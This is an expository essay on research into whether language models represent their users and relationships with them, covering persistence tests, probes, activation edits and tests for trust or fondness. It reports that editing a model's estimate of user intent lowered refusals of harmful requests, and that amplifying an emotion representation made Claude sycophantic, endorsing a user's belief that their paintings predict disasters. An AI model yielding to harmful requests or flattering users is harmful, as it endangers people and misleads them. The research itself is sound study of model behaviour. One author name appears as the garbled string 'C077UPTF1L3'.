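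*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing a relationship in this way. Chen's scale runs from replies that send the user towards other people to replies that present the model as the user's only support. Chen first used system prompts to move small open models towards one end or the other, then replaced both prompts with the same generic one and continued the conversations with identical neutral messages. To measure the result, Chen copied each history, added the same test message, scored the reply and discarded the copy.

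The two groups stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index even after the prompts that had separated them were gone. When Chen added turns that pushed a model away from its established stance, removing those turns restored the stance, but continuing the conversation with them still in place did not. Reordering the turns that had set the stance made little difference.

Chen argues that the model stores the relationship as knowledge and not as an instruction. The results are compatible with this, but they could also arise because models tend to continue in the manner of their earlier replies, which differed between the two groups' histories. A swap that matched the wording could help separate these explanations. The stance also wasn't unusually persistent. When Chen removed the prompt and compared what remained, the stance scored 0.46, against 0.58 for preferences about topics and 0.78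 for facts about the user.

Small differences may also be hard to measure. Human raters agreed well on extreme replies (α = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but barely agreed on those in between. Showing AI judges the whole conversation did not make them agree more on these middle replies. The 0.4-point difference in the invented example might therefore be much harder to detect than the margin of error suggests.

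### The argument that a model has only text

Some people think these tests are unnecessary because a model receives only text, so the wording, topic and instructions must explain its tone without any need for relational adaptation. C077UPTF1L3 and Schubert give a related account in *Role Adaptation, Safety Enforcement, and Coherence in Dialogical AI Systems*. They attribute changes in manner to gradual, reversible adjustments in the form of the replies, and treat safety rules as a separate layer that doesn't relax. Their account is a useful warning against treating a firmer tone as a sign of hidden access or agency, but it can't rule out an internal representation of the user, because they deliberately make no claims about what happens inside a model.

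A doctor who has only read a patient's file may conclude that the patient is easily frightened and phrase a letter accordingly. Similarly, a model whose only information about a user comes from the context could combine scattered remarks into an internal estimate of who the user is, or of how the two of them get on, and this estimate could affect many later replies. Attributing a change in tone to the context would then be correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the estimate.

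To test whether models do this, researchers have to find such a representation and change it without changing the text. If the replies change, the representation helps determine them.

### What models represent about their users

Researchers often look for user representations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about the user from the model's activations. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified users' demographic groups with 100% accuracy using activations from the first half of the model's layers.

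A probe can score highly even if the model hasn't formed a view of the user. Garg (2026, *How High Is 0.6?*) re-examined a 2024 study that used probes to read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a Llama model. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier that saw only short sequences from the conversation's text reached 92–98%. If a user mentions their grandchildren, for example, a program can guess their age from the text alone. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

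Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* because they changed the representation as well as reading it. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the users in real chats and adversarial prompts, covering 13 attributes including emotional state, intent, interaction style and trust in AI. They then trained a compression of each model's activations into 128 numbers, so that a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation would give the same answers about the user from those numbers.

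Editing the numbers changed what the model inferred about the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit switched 78% of the answers to a chosen alternative, compared with 21% for a similar edit to the full activations and 13% for a random edit. Such edits could also change a film recommendation or the protagonist of a story.

In the most relevant result, Holmov and colleagues shifted Llama's internal estimate of the user's intent from adversarial to benign without changing the user's harmful requests. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Editing the model's estimate of the user's gender had about as little effect as a random edit. So how a model treats a user can depend on its internal estimate of what that user is like, even when the text stays the same.

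This is not yet a representation of a relationship. The trust attribute, for instance, was about whether the user trusts AI, not whether the model trusts the user. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational manner were also almost the same in the models' activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. The models may therefore form a single rough estimate that someone is friendly and safe, which a stranger's first message could also produce. The edits weren't very precise either, since untargeted attributes changed 37% of the time in Llama. All three models were fairly small, and it is unclear how such estimates develop in longer interactions.

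Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on users who state their attributes outright scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Such a probe may detect scepticism when a user writes "I'm a sceptic about AI" but miss it when the user never says so.

A model's internal estimate of its user, at least of the user's age, can also change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes an experiment in which a new user took over partway through a conversation. The model usually updated its estimate of the user's age group within one or two turns, or immediately if the text announced the change.

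### What models represent about emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. These representations aren't specific to Claude and its user, since very similar ones appear in dialogues between two characters called Person 1 and Person 2. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. The researchers also looked for a signal that continuously tracked one character's emotional state, but found no convincing evidence of one.

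In eight test messages, the representation for "loving" became stronger just before Claude's reply, whether the user had learned a fact about honey or complained that the last answer was useless. This looks more like a general habit of responding with care than affection for a particular person. Artificially strengthening the representation made Claude more sycophantic. When a user feared that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested coincidence, but with the representation strengthened it wrote, "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention."

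Past kindness could affect a later reply even without a continuous signal. Sofroniew and colleagues note that a model can use attention to retrieve information about emotions from earlier in the conversation when it becomes relevant. A model could therefore respond to a long history of trust without keeping a representation of trust constantly active.

### Thin and thick relational adaptation

Users who say that a model has a relationship with them may mean only that its replies depend on their shared history, even when the wording, topic and rules are the same. Or they may mean something stronger, that the model has a lasting attitude towards them in particular, such as trust or fondness.

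Behaviour alone could provide evidence for the thin sense. A tester would need to show that models behave differently after matched histories with and without signs of trust, as in the invented example, and repeat the result with many users and several models. Finding no difference would count against the thin sense if the test could detect a small effect. Ding and colleagues' swaps were a step towards such a test, but their sessions were mostly software work, so they provide little evidence about users who confide in a model.

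Claiming that a model has an attitude in the thick sense requires evidence that the attitude lasts. It should appear across topics, and in later chats when the model has access to the history. If a model seems fond of someone only when they discuss their feelings, the topic is a better explanation. Affectionate words are also weak evidence, since two copies of a model can produce them when talking only to each other. Stronger evidence would be that the model is also more willing to give this user an unwelcome warning, or that it asks about a medical appointment they mentioned weeks earlier, provided that no instruction told it to.

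The attitude should also be directed at the right person. After a long, affectionate chat, a tester could write, "This is her sister, I'm borrowing her laptop." If the model is just as affectionate with the sister, its warmth depends on the transcript and not on who is typing. If it becomes more reserved and then warms up again when the user returns, it is at least keeping track of the person. That still wouldn't prove fondness, because the model could have learned the pattern from the many examples in human writing of people being more formal with a friend's sister.

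Researchers could look inside the model for a representation of this user's standing with the model that is separate from a general estimate that someone is benign. Changing that representation should affect the warmth, the warnings and the response to the sister together. If changing it affected only the number of kind words, the representation would be closer to a control for style.

Even if a model represents fondness for a user, it might not be fond of them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion representations affect its output but don't cause the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in living things.

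It is also unclear in what sense an attitude would last if the model had to reconstruct it from text each time it replied. A person's fondness for a friend doesn't disappear during sleep, but the friendship has changed that person's brain, whereas deleting the notes and transcripts would leave no trace of the user in the model. If a different company's model received the same notes and behaved the same way, it would be odd to say that the attitude belonged to the first model.

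Trust may be easier to test than fondness, because trusting someone can partly mean relying on what they say. Suppose a user has reported experimental results to a model for months, and every result the model could check was correct. The user now reports a surprising result that the model can't check. If the model accepts it more readily than it would accept the same report from an otherwise similar stranger whose earlier results were often wrong, the user's record has affected its judgement. If this effect is trust in the user, it should disappear when the model learns that someone else wrote the report.
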